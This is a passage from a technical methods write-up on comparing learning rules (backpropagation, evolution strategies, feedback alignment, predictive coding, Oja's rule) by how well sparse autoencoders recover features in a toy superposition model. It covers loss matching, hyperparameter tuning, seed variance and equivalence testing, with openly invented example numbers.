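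The final comparison needs equal tuning effort for every method. Otherwise, an experimenter could unfairly favour backpropagation by finding its ideal learning rate and guessing the rates for the other methods. But equal tuning doesn't equalise the losses, since a rule may be worse at the task even with its best settings.

Comparing checkpoints with matched loss controls for differences in loss. Plotting recovery against loss extends this comparison to the whole run, using a series of checkpoints from each network and separate autoencoders for each checkpoint. If the points from all arms fall on one curve, differences in loss can account for the differences in recovery. If one arm's curve lies above another's over the same range of losses, something besides loss affects recovery.

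The curve is the most informative of the five but also takes the most work. Eight checkpoints with six values of k require 48 autoencoders per network for each type of autoencoder. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so eight points from one network are much weaker evidence than one point from each of eight networks.

### Loss is an effect of the learning rule

The loss results from the learning rule, so matching on loss can remove a real effect of the rule, such as recovering few features because it trains the network poorly. Correcting for a difference in the data doesn't have this problem, because the experimenter sets the data.

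There are therefore two questions to ask.

- **The finished-network question:** if people train networks with this rule as well as they can, how many features will an autoencoder recover?
- **The equal-loss question:** among networks that do the task equally well, does the rule affect how many features an autoencoder recovers?

Someone who expects to inspect networks trained by a new method needs to compare finished networks, because those are the ones they will inspect. Comparing networks at equal loss is useful for finding out why recovery differs, and in particular whether the learning rule affects how features are arranged apart from how well the network performs.

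Comparing finished networks can easily give a different answer from comparing networks at equal loss. In an invented example, backpropagation has a recovery score of 0.60 when its loss passes 0.20, and it finishes with a loss of 0.12 and a score of 0.80. Feedback alignment finishes with a loss of 0.20 and a score of 0.60. The gap in recovery score is 0.20 between the finished networks and zero at equal loss. Both results are correct. Feedback alignment's finished network is harder to interpret than backpropagation's, but no harder than backpropagation's network was at the same loss.

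The equal-loss comparison also has a weakness, because it stops the better rule early. At a loss of 0.20, backpropagation's feature directions are still moving, while those of feedback alignment have settled. A difference between them could therefore come from the learning rule or from comparing a partly trained network with a finished one. The learning rate is also still high at an early checkpoint, which makes the weights noisier.

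A few extra backpropagation runs can remove the effect of the learning rate if they use a shorter schedule, so that the learning rate has already fallen to its final value when the loss reaches 0.20. The directions could still improve with more training, so the size of the average update should appear next to every matched score. An average update close to zero means the network has settled.

In untied networks, the evolution strategy's random walk continues after the loss has levelled off. A checkpoint taken when the loss first reaches 0.13 and another taken 20,000 steps later could therefore have the same loss but different coherence. This is a reason to take a checkpoint when each arm first reaches that loss, and to score the final weights as well.

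Matching networks by loss can also select unusual ones. If only three of ten feedback alignment runs reach the shared loss, those three probably had favourable starting weights or feedback matrices. Comparing them with all ten backpropagation runs would make feedback alignment look better than it is. The shared loss should therefore be one that nearly every run in the compared arms reaches.

### Two networks with the same loss

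Two networks can have exactly the same total loss and still be very different. For instance, two invented networks for the running example are both untied and have a loss of 0.263.

Network A represents 16 features as eight opposite pairs and drops the other 16. This is the arrangement from the table of reference losses.

Network B starts as a fully trained network that represents all 32 features with a loss of 0.12. Then its decoder U and its biases are multiplied by 0.41. A ReLU passes such a factor through unchanged, so every output is now 41% of what it was. To see what this does to the loss, multiply the outputs x′ by a general factor a:

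L(a) = E‖x − ax′‖²

This is a quadratic function of a. It equals 0.533 at a = 0, where the output is always zero. It has its minimum of 0.12 at a = 1, because otherwise training could have lowered the loss further just by rescaling the decoder. Therefore

L(a) = 0.12 + 0.413(1 − a)²

and L(0.41) is 0.263.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Features represented | 16 | 32 |
| Error on each represented feature | 0.0004 | about 0.0082 |
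| Error on each dropped feature | 0.0160 | None dropped |
| Total loss | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Highest possible recovery score | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The rescaling did not change W, so the autoencoder receives identical activations from network B and the fully trained network. Its recovery score is also the same, although the loss has more than doubled. A learning rule could produce a similar result if it applied strong weight decay to the decoder or trained the decoder more slowly than the encoder.

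To distinguish network B from network A, the experimenter can freeze W, train a new decoder and new biases by backpropagation until they converge, and record the loss. This refitted loss would be about 0.12 for network B and still about 0.263 for network A. It depends only on W, so it measures the same thing that the autoencoder works on. Each output has only nine parameters to fit (eight weights and a bias), so the calculation takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint. The experimenter should match arms on the ordinary test loss, which measures how well the network does its task, and then compare them again at equal refitted loss.

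Neither total would distinguish network A from a network that represented all 32 features roughly because its encoder was poor. For that, the experimenter needs the loss of each feature:

e_i = E[(x′_i − x_i)²]

Since it doesn't matter which features a network drops, sorting the 32 values from smallest to largest gives a profile that can be compared between networks. The mean absolute difference between the profiles of A and B is 0.0078, about half the variance of a feature. The sampling error of a single e_i is at most about 0.0003 with 100,000 test inputs, so a difference this large would be obvious. Differences between pairs of backpropagation runs show how much variation to expect under a single rule.

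If two arms have different profiles at the shared loss, the experimenter can search their saved checkpoints for the pair, one from each arm, with the closest profiles. If even that pair differs more than two backpropagation runs usually do, the rules solve the task in different ways, and the networks will not be equivalent whatever losses are chosen.

Evidence from language models suggests that profiles will match closely when all the arms are gradient methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon, from the same starting weights and on the same data, then compared their validation losses on many small sets of text. In a model with 124 million parameters, the losses under any two optimisers differed by nearly the same amount on every set. With each model's average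 loss subtracted, the agreement between Adam and each of the other five exceeded 0.95 after 2,000 steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training on data from a different source could break the pattern.

The same models had quite different weights and hidden states, so a matching profile doesn't imply a matching representation. That makes profiles useful for this experiment, because if two arms have the same profile but different recovery scores, differences in which features each network reconstructs well can't explain the gap. Nobody appears to have tested whether the pattern extends to evolution strategies or local rules.

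Optimisers can also fit the same targets but make different internal errors. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) compared networks that had to learn individual concepts from counts alone. Adam satisfied all 256 training counts in 32 of 32 runs, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did so in 28 of 32. Concept errors remained in all 32 Adam runs and in at least 17 of the SGD runs. The learning rates were chosen partly because they produced such errors, so these results show that the errors can occur but don't establish how common they are.

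### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

The best-known comparison of networks with equal output is by Kumar and colleagues. Each of their networks draws a picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour, so running the network on all pixels shows its behaviour on every input. Plotting a hidden neuron's activity at each pixel shows that neuron's behaviour as a picture too.

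Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull that users of the Picbreeder website evolved. They converted the evolved network that generates the picture into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, and the hidden neurons show irregular patches. Changing one weight of the evolved network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, while changing any weight of the trained network distorted the picture without any clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's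 representation fractured and entangled. The contrast remained when they looked at the neurons' activity along other axes and when they moved the weights in random directions, so it isn't just a result of which axes the neurons use.

This shows that equal output can hide different internals, but it doesn't isolate the learning rule. Much else differed:

- People chose which pictures to breed, and they may have preferred symmetric ones.
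- The evolutionary search had no target, while gradient descent had the finished skull as its target from the start.
- The evolved networks began small and gained neurons and connections over time.
- Symmetry appeared long before the skull did, so later changes built on it.

Kumar and colleagues discuss these factors and cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce given Picbreeder pictures without human selection. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. Since the algorithm was the same, having a target seems to have changed the result, which suggests that open-ended search matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients.

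Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) later tested some of the other factors in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, gave most of its weights new random values and retrained it with Adam. Some hidden neurons became symmetric and regular, although the result was fragile and never matched the original. They also removed near-duplicate neurons from a dense trained network, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features clearer. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights didn't make the features clearer. So the wiring probably explains part of the contrast that Kumar and colleagues found.

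Do and colleagues compared optimisers by scoring each network on the share of its weights that could be changed without making the picture unrecognisable to a vision-language model. Muon reached a lower training loss than Adam, and the networks with lower losses had higher scores. Do and colleagues conclude that better minima lead to better structure. Without checkpoints at equal loss, though, we cannot tell whether Muon organises a network differently or just gets further in training.

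*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures instead of people. Changing single weights in a network that evolved this way to draw a skull mostly left the picture looking like a skull, unlike in the gradient-trained network. However, no weight neatly controlled the mouth or eyes. The skull was also much cruder than the original, so the two networks didn't have equal output.

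Gradient descent can also produce networks with more regular structure. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) used it to train a network to draw the Picbreeder butterfly while also making its hidden activity easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct. The hidden neurons respected the butterfly's symmetry much better than those of a network trained by ordinary gradient descent, and the two networks drew nearly identical pictures.

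*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), by two of Kumar's coauthors, shows that the difference has practical effects even when the losses are equally low. Lehman and Stanley retrained both kinds of network on only part of a picture, first to produce a variation such as an open mouth and then to restore the original. After 30 of these cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The evolved networks forgot much less than the gradient-trained ones, even after a search over the latter's depth, size, optimiser and activation function.

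In the control experiments, networks trained by gradient descent with the evolved network's own wiring forgot more than the larger, tuned ones, so the wiring alone didn't protect them from forgetting. Adding spare neurons to an evolved network made it forget more. Training new networks to copy the distances between an evolved network's hidden states made them forget less, even though gradient descent had set all their weights. When the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, which doesn't fit the evolved structure, every kind of network forgot a lot.

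The toy model has less room for such hidden differences than these deep networks. If two toy networks give the same output for every input, and no output is always zero, the only other difference that can affect an autoencoder is the choice of A in untied networks, which the standard factorisation removes. *Learning the identity* (2026) describes the same freedom in deep networks and finds that the noise in gradient descent favours particular choices. The main risk in the toy experiment is therefore that networks with equal loss give different outputs, which the profiles can detect.

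### Gradient optimisers at matched loss

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the matched-loss idea to optimisers in a model simple enough for proofs. The model is a one-layer classifier whose classes form groups, such as breeds of dog. Each input has a component of strength a shared by its group and a component of strength b specific to its class, with a no larger than b. The classifier can lower its loss by separating the groups or by separating the classes within them.

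Let ρ be the strength of the separation between groups divided by the strength of the separation within them. With n classes per group and idealised optimisers without momentum,

ρ_Muon = √(a²n + b²)/b

ρ_Adam = 1 + an/b

For a = b and n = 100, these are about 10 and 101. Ruan and colleagues compare the classifiers when each first reaches a given loss. A larger ρ means the classifier reached that loss mainly by separating groups. Ruan and colleagues prove that, for large numbers of groups and classes, the classifier trained with Muon has a larger average margin between the correct class and its closest rival, and spreads its representation more evenly over the available dimensions. The choice of optimiser can therefore change the representation at a given loss, even when all the methods use the exact gradient.

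The proof also illustrates a problem with stopping a network early. For Muon and Adam, ρ stays constant throughout training, so the same one wins at any shared loss. For plain gradient descent, ρ changes during training, and the theorem ranks Muon above gradient descent only while the shared loss isn't extremely small. A curve of recovery against loss can show which case applies, whereas a single checkpoint can't.

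In their experiments on real networks, Ruan and colleagues matched the training budget instead of the loss and tuned each optimiser's learning rate separately. They measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of dimensions in use. In a vision transformer, the average over layers was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. These figures compare finished networks, so part of the gap may reflect how far each optimiser had reduced the loss. A higher effective rank also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will recover more features. In the toy experiment, the Adam and plain gradient descent groups should be matched on loss, like the other arms.

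### Choosing the shared loss

The shared loss should be low enough to require superposition, which in the running example means below 0.385. Above that value, one network in a matched pair could use superposition while the other doesn't. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) studied a similar model that cubes its outputs instead of applying a ReLU. They proved that on extremely sparse data with many more features than hidden units, the best network with superposition lowers the loss by m² times as much as the best one without it, up to a constant factor, where m is the number of hidden units.

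A high shared loss would also tend to select networks that training has barely changed. The random starting network has a loss of about 1.1, and training can halve this just by shrinking the outputs. At a shared loss of 0.5, all the arms might score about the same as the untrained control because their feature directions are still nearly the same as at the start.

The following procedure takes these points into account.

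1. Train a few pilot networks per arm to the end, with starting weights that the main runs won't use. Measure the loss on one fixed set of 100,000 test inputs, so that sampling error affects all arms alike.
2. Note the highest final loss among each arm's pilot networks. Set aside any arm for which this is above 0.38.
3. Take the highest of the remaining values and add about 0.01. This is the shared loss, and nearly all the main runs should reach it.
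4. If some arms get much lower, choose a second shared loss for them in the same way.
5. Fix these values before training any autoencoders, so that the recovery scores can't influence the choice.
6. In the main runs, save the weights when the loss first reaches each shared value and stays there at the next measurement. Measure often enough that the saved network is within 0.002 of the target.
7. Score the matched and final checkpoints of every network, and several others from each run for the curve. Report the refitted loss and the loss profile with each score.

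Suppose the highest final losses in the pilot runs are 0.12 for backpropagation, 0.13 for the evolution strategy, 0.14 for predictive coding, 0.20 for feedback alignment and 0.36 for Oja's rule, and that Oja's rule passes step 2. Including Oja's rule in the matching would raise the shared loss to 0.37. The ReLU in the readout can explain a loss that high, so it is better to leave Oja's rule out, match the other four arms at 0.21, and also compare the best three at 0.15.

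The results should still include an arm that never reaches the shared loss. Its final recovery score can be used in the comparison of finished networks like any other arm's. In the equal-loss comparison, its entry should be "not reached", with its final loss and the number of runs that came close. The experimenter can also compare it with backpropagation checkpoints at the weaker arm's final loss, provided the results state that only the weaker arm had finished training. For Oja's rule, that would mean using a backpropagation checkpoint at a loss of 0.36, when the network may have learned little, so the network at initialisation and the matched-length control are more useful comparisons.

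If only some runs of an arm reach the shared loss, the results should include the proportion that did, such as 6 of 10, and the scores of both groups. Averaging only the successful runs would hide the failures. Training the unsuccessful runs for longer is reasonable if their loss is still falling, but every arm should then have the same option, and the final scores should come from the extended runs.

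## Tuning budgets, seeds and statistical analysis

Comparing networks at equal loss removes one source of unfairness, but others remain, such as unequal tuning effort. Running the same number of trials for every method is not enough to equalize that effort.

### How the search space can decide a ranking

Researchers usually choose a training method's settings, such as the learning rate, by trying many combinations from fixed ranges, called the search space. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that the search space may be the most important reason why published rankings differ. They repeated an experiment in which Adam had classified small images less accurately than plain gradient descent. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, as the original study had done, Adam again did worse. When they also tuned the momentum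 and ε, a constant in the denominator of Adam's update, all four optimisers in the experiment reached nearly the same test error.

Settings that define a learning rule should stay fixed during tuning, because changing them can turn one rule into another. Adam with a very large ε, for example, behaves like gradient descent with momentum, so with enough tuning Adam should never do worse. In the toy experiment, predictive coding approaches gradient descent as β shrinks, so a search over β could turn the predictive coding arm into a second backpropagation arm. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow average of past gradients to AdamW, a standard version of Adam. But the average phased in over 500,000 steps, far longer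 than any run, so the entry was effectively AdamW.

A wider search space can give worse results. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tuned AdamW over two search spaces, one inside the other. With 20 trials, the narrow space gave better results on all eight tasks. On one image classifier, the error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the wide one. A researcher who tuned a new method over the narrow space and the baseline over the wide one could therefore report an improvement that came only from the choice of search space.

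Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found poorly tuned baselines in research on language models. Several new optimisers had been reported to train up to twice as fast as AdamW. Tuning the learning rate alone made one popular AdamW recipe up to twice as fast, and no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

The number of tuning trials can also change which method does best. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four methods. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo, which adds an outer momentum step to AdamW, did best because only 1% of its settings failed. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon overtook it, although about 70% of their settings failed.

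### A tuning protocol

Fifty tuning trials per arm is a reasonable budget. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained control policies on recorded data and recommended 25 to 50 trials as a compromise. In continuous control, most of the improvement from tuning came within that range, although the ranking of algorithms took more trials to settle. In 92% of their combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds, so extra seeds can't make up for a poor search.

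Methods with more settings suffer when trials are limited, so each arm here has two.

| Arm | Settings to search | Settings that stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Peak learning rate, step at which it starts to fall | No momentum |
| Adam | Peak learning rate, momentum | Other constants at their defaults |
| Evolution strategy | Step size α, perturbation size σ | 256 pairs |
| Feedback alignment | Learning rate, scale of B | B random and constant |
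| Predictive coding | Learning rate, step at which it starts to fall | β = 1, 50 settling steps |
| Oja | Encoder and decoder learning rates | Centred inputs |

The protocol has six steps.

1. Run 20 wide trials per arm to find sensible ranges. Choose the ranges separately, because the same learning rate can have very different effects under different rules.
2. Draw 50 random settings per arm and train each from three tuning seeds for the full 30,000 steps. Failed runs count as trials.
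3. Select the setting with the lowest average reconstruction loss on a validation set.
4. If any arm's best setting is at the edge of its range, shift the range and give every arm another 50 trials.
5. Train the main networks from new seeds and leave the tuning networks out of the results.
6. Publish the ranges and the results of every trial.

*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) follows a similar procedure, with equal numbers of trials, and retrains the winner from scratch. To save computation, its trials run for only a fifth of the full length, but Wen and colleagues found that rankings can flip late in training as the learning rate falls. The toy networks are small enough to train at full length in every trial, which avoids this risk.

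Selecting settings by their recovery scores would inflate those scores. If all 50 settings were equally good and the recovery score had a standard deviation of 0.10 between networks, the highest of the 50 three-seed averages would still be about 0.13 above the true mean by chance. Re-evaluating the chosen setting on new seeds would remove this bias, but the experiment would then measure how recoverable a rule's networks can be when tuned for recovery. Such tuning is impossible for an ordinary network because its true features are unknown.

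Settings with nearly equal loss may still differ in recovery. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes how AlgoPerf's original competition repeated each tuning study five times and scored the median. A check that needs less compute is to draw 25 of the 50 trials at random, five times, and train ten networks with the best setting from each draw. If recovery varies as much between these settings as between arms, the experimenter can't attribute a gap between arms to the learning rule.

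The autoencoders also need fixed rules. The main test can use a TopK autoencoder with k = 2, the whole number closest to the average of 1.6 active features. Results for other values of k can be reported as secondary. Reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing k, as Bal's results showed, but it is suitable for setting the autoencoder's learning rate once k is fixed.

### Starting scale, weight decay and batch noise

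A feature direction of length 2 has to move twice as far as one of length 1 to turn through the same angle. An arm that starts with larger weights may therefore keep more of its random initial arrangement, which is another reason to start every arm from the same weights. If a rule trains much better from another scale, both gradient arms need an extra group of runs starting at that scale.

Weight decay shortens feature directions and can rebalance the two layers, so using it in only one arm could by itself create a difference between arms. Using the same value in every arm may also be unfair, because Wen and colleagues found that the best value was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends tuning decay jointly with the learning rate. The simplest solution is to use no decay in the main arms. Every batch contains new inputs, so the networks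 don't need it to prevent overfitting.

All arms should use the same batches of 1,024 inputs in the same order, because batch size may affect how the methods rank. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars, a method that reduces gradient noise, while another benchmark found the reverse. They attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, since noise reduction helps most when batches are small. Training a few extra networks with batches of 256 and 4,096, with the learning rate retuned for each, would show whether the result depends on batch size.

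### Why there are two gradient arms

The gap between Adam and plain gradient descent shows how much the optimiser alone matters, and it may not be small. In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Stupariu and Manolache (2026) tuned Adam and Muon separately on 3D shape recognition. The largest curvature of the loss was 5 to 22 times as high at Muon's solutions as at Adam's. In one network, the final hidden layer also used about twice as many effective dimensions when trained with Muon. Training with Muon also gave higher accuracy, so better training may explain part of the difference. In *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), models trained with separately tuned optimisers had statistically indistinguishable errors on financial data but, according to the title, learned different functions.

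Plain gradient descent is the reference here because most of the local rules also use plain steps. If a rule differs from plain gradient descent but matches Adam, the gap is no larger than the gap between two gradient optimisers.

### Variation between networks, autoencoders and data

A recovery score depends on the network's starting weights and batches, the autoencoder's starting weights, and the inputs used to train and test the autoencoder. Each needs its own seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) used one seed for both the autoencoder's starting weights and its data, so its comparison between seeds can't separate the effects of the two.

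Starting weights alone can greatly change which features a model learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights, using the same activations in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other autoencoder, with cosines of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with about 32,000 latents shared only 42% of them on the small language model Pythia-160M, and those with 131,000 latents shared 30% on Llama 3 8B.

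Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared only their decoder directions. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also tested other types of autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
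|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| Batch TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

Longer training didn't remove the instability. With ten times as much data as in the main setup, about 8% of TopK latents remained unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. They found the plane too, but the directions they learned for the 20 features in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A learning rule that crowds features into a few dimensions could therefore make the autoencoders trained on its models vary more, so the analysis shouldn't assume equal variances across learning rules.

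Agreement between autoencoders is a poor substitute for recovery in the toy model because directions can match by chance. In 8 dimensions, a random direction has a 68% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.7 with at least one of 64 other random directions.

The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million activations. For a batch TopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to the reference. A few autoencoders in the toy experiment should therefore train for twice as long, to check that recovery, and not just reconstruction error, has levelled off.

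With n networks per arm and a autoencoders per network, the variance of an arm's mean score is

(σ_N² + σ_A²/a)/n

where σ_N is the standard deviation between networks and σ_A the standard deviation between autoencoders on the same network. If these are 0.08 and 0.06, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.10. Training three autoencoders per network reduces the number of networks needed by about a quarter but more than doubles the number of autoencoders. One per network is usually the better choice.

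The two parts can be estimated from ten pilot networks per arm by training nine autoencoders on each network, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and three data samples. The scoring inputs add little variation, since with 50,000 of them the sampling error of a network's average score is only about 0.002.

### The network is the unit of replication

Ten networks with 32 features each produce 320 feature scores, but these are not 320 independent results. All the features in a network come from the same training run and compete for the same 8 dimensions. If scores within a network have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the arm's mean is larger than for independent scores by a factor of

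1 + (32 − 1)ρ

For ρ = 0.2 the factor is 7.2, so the 320 scores carry as much information as 44 independent ones. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and two arms differ by 0.06. The gap is then 0.9 standard errors, but treating features as independent would inflate it to 2.5 and make it look significant. Several autoencoders trained on one network don't count as extra networks either. The analysis should first average the 32 scores within each network, then compare these averages between arms.

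### Testing for equal recovery

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two arms are equal. Suppose two arms of five networks differ by 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each. The p-value is about 0.24, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.23. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a gap of more than seven features out of 32.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the main runs, the experimenter chooses a margin below which a difference is too small to matter. A margin of 0.05 corresponds to 1.6 features out of 32. The test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a true difference of −0.05 or lower and one against 0.05 or higher. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The same interval leads to one of three verdicts:

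- **Equivalent:** the whole interval is inside the margin.
- **Different:** the whole interval is outside it, on one side.
- **Undecided:** the interval crosses a boundary.

If the true difference is zero, the number of networks per arm for 80% power is

n = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)²/margin²

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, and 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side, or 20% in total. With σ = 0.10 and a margin of 0.05, n is 68.5, which rounds up to 69 networks per arm.

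| Standard deviation | Margin | Networks per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 155 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 429 |

Training 414 networks, 69 in each of six arms, is feasible at this size. An evolution run takes minutes, and training an autoencoder needs about an eightieth as much arithmetic as that run.

The real standard deviation has to come from pilot networks. If the true difference is 0.02 instead of zero, showing equivalence takes about 138 networks per arm. With 69 networks per arm, a verdict of "different" has 80% power only if the true gap is about 0.09 or more. Because the experiment makes five comparisons with plain gradient descent, each test should use a 1% level to keep the chance of any false verdict at or below 5%. This raises the requirement from 69 to 105 networks per arm.

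### A table fixed in advance

With several arms, scores and checkpoints, it would be easy to explain any result after the fact, so the experimenter should publish a table like this one before the main runs. The first column compares a rule's networks at the end of training with those of plain gradient descent.

| Finished networks | Further result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent at equal loss, and both arms above the untrained control | Recovery under the two rules differs by less than 0.05 |
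| Equivalent | Different at equal loss | The rules reach similar recovery at different losses |
| Equivalent | Both arms equivalent to the untrained control | Sparse inputs are enough to explain the recovery |
| Different | Equivalent to Adam | A change of gradient optimiser can produce a gap this large |
| Different | Also different from Adam, but equivalent to plain gradient descent at equal loss | The gap goes with the loss that the rule reaches |
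| Different | Also different from Adam, and from plain gradient descent at equal loss | Something besides loss affects recovery |
| Different | Also different from Adam, but shared loss not reached | Finished networks differ, for an unknown reason |
| Undecided | Any | No verdict; report the interval |

If a further result is undecided or doesn't fit any row, the conclusion goes no further than the first column.

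### An invented data set from start to finish

In this invented example, the best learning rate for feedback alignment is at the top of its range after 50 trials, so the experimenter shifts the range and gives every arm another 50 trials. The standard deviation across pilot networks is then about 0.10, so the main runs use 69 networks per arm, with a 5% significance level and shared losses of 0.15 and 0.21.

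| Arm | Final loss | Mean recovery | Standard deviation | Difference from plain gradient descent (90% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.10 | | |
| Adam | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | Equivalent |
| Evolution strategy | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.10 | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) | Equivalent |
| Predictive coding | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.11 | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) | Undecided |
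| Feedback alignment | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.12 | −0.19 (−0.22 to −0.16) | Different |
| Oja | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.11 | −0.31 (−0.34 to −0.28) | Different |
| Untrained control | 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.11 | −0.32 (−0.35 to −0.29) | Different |

At a loss of 0.15, the evolution strategy and plain gradient descent both score 0.70, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.03 for the difference. Both score far above the untrained control, so the first row of the conclusions table applies.

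Feedback alignment also scores 0.20 below Adam, so the choice of gradient optimiser doesn't explain its lower score. Of its 69 networks, 66 reach a loss of 0.21. At that loss they score 0.54, compared with 0.55 for plain gradient descent. The interval for the difference is −0.04 to 0.02, which counts as equivalent. Feedback alignment's finished networks are harder to interpret, and this gap is associated with their higher loss.

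Oja's rule never reaches either shared loss, so the results show only that its finished networks have lower recovery. Its score is equivalent to the untrained control's, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.04, as expected if the rule produces a random projection.

For predictive coding, an ordinary significance test would find a difference, since the interval excludes zero, but the gap could be as small as 0.01 or as large as 0.07. If the true gap is 0.04, showing that it lies within the margin would take nearly 1,400 networks per arm. If the standard factorisation W* raised predictive coding's score to 0.73 and left that of plain gradient descent at 0.74, this would suggest that predictive coding divides the computation between the layers differently. The table has no row for that pattern, so the experimenter should report it as a hypothesis and test it on new networks.

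## What a toy result says about larger networks

The toy model makes several things easier for a learning rule than a large network does, so it probably hides some differences between rules. A few of its simplifications could instead exaggerate differences.

### Ready-made features, one bottleneck and few dimensions

Every feature in the toy model is a coordinate of the input, so the network only has to preserve the features, and even random weights give each one a direction. A language model receives text and has to compute most of its features, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. If a learning rule never gets the network to compute a feature, there may be nothing for an autoencoder to find. The toy model therefore makes weak learning rules look better than they would in a network that has to compute its features.

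In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) simulated gene-expression counts that depended on a chain of hidden variables, trained ordinary autoencoders to compress the counts, and then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed activity. The sparse autoencoders' latents tracked the counts and the variables directly behind them almost perfectly, but no single latent represented the original variables at the start of the chain. Recovering input coordinates, as in toy models of superposition, is therefore close to a best case for finding the variables behind a network's data.

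The toy model also has only one bottleneck, so errors pass back through a single matrix. Local rules differ most from backpropagation when errors pass through many layers. Feedback alignment may do fairly well on the toy task, even though it failed almost completely on the 50-layer image classifier described earlier. Evolution strategies don't send errors back, so depth is less of a problem for them than the number of parameters. With 256 pairs, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.57 in the untied toy network, but only 0.016 in a network with a million parameters. For both methods, the toy model understates the difference from backpropagation in larger networks.

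Having only eight dimensions can instead exaggerate the differences between learning rules. A random W in the running example usually has two features with a cosine above 0.8, and a learning rule can improve recovery by separating them. In a layer with 768 dimensions and the same four features per dimension, the largest cosine among random directions is about 0.19. A rule would gain much less by separating close pairs there, although small overlaps can still add up if many features are active at once.

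The evolution strategy's drift may matter more in wide layers. The earlier estimate, that drift typically changes each cosine by 0.03, doesn't depend on the width if the number of features per dimension and the training schedule stay the same. A change of 0.03 is small compared with the typical cosine of 0.35 in 8 dimensions, but nearly as large as the typical cosine of 0.036 in 768 dimensions. The estimate is a rough guide at best, because it assumes that the hidden space is only slightly stretched, which may not hold in a wide layer.

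### Neurons and preferred axes

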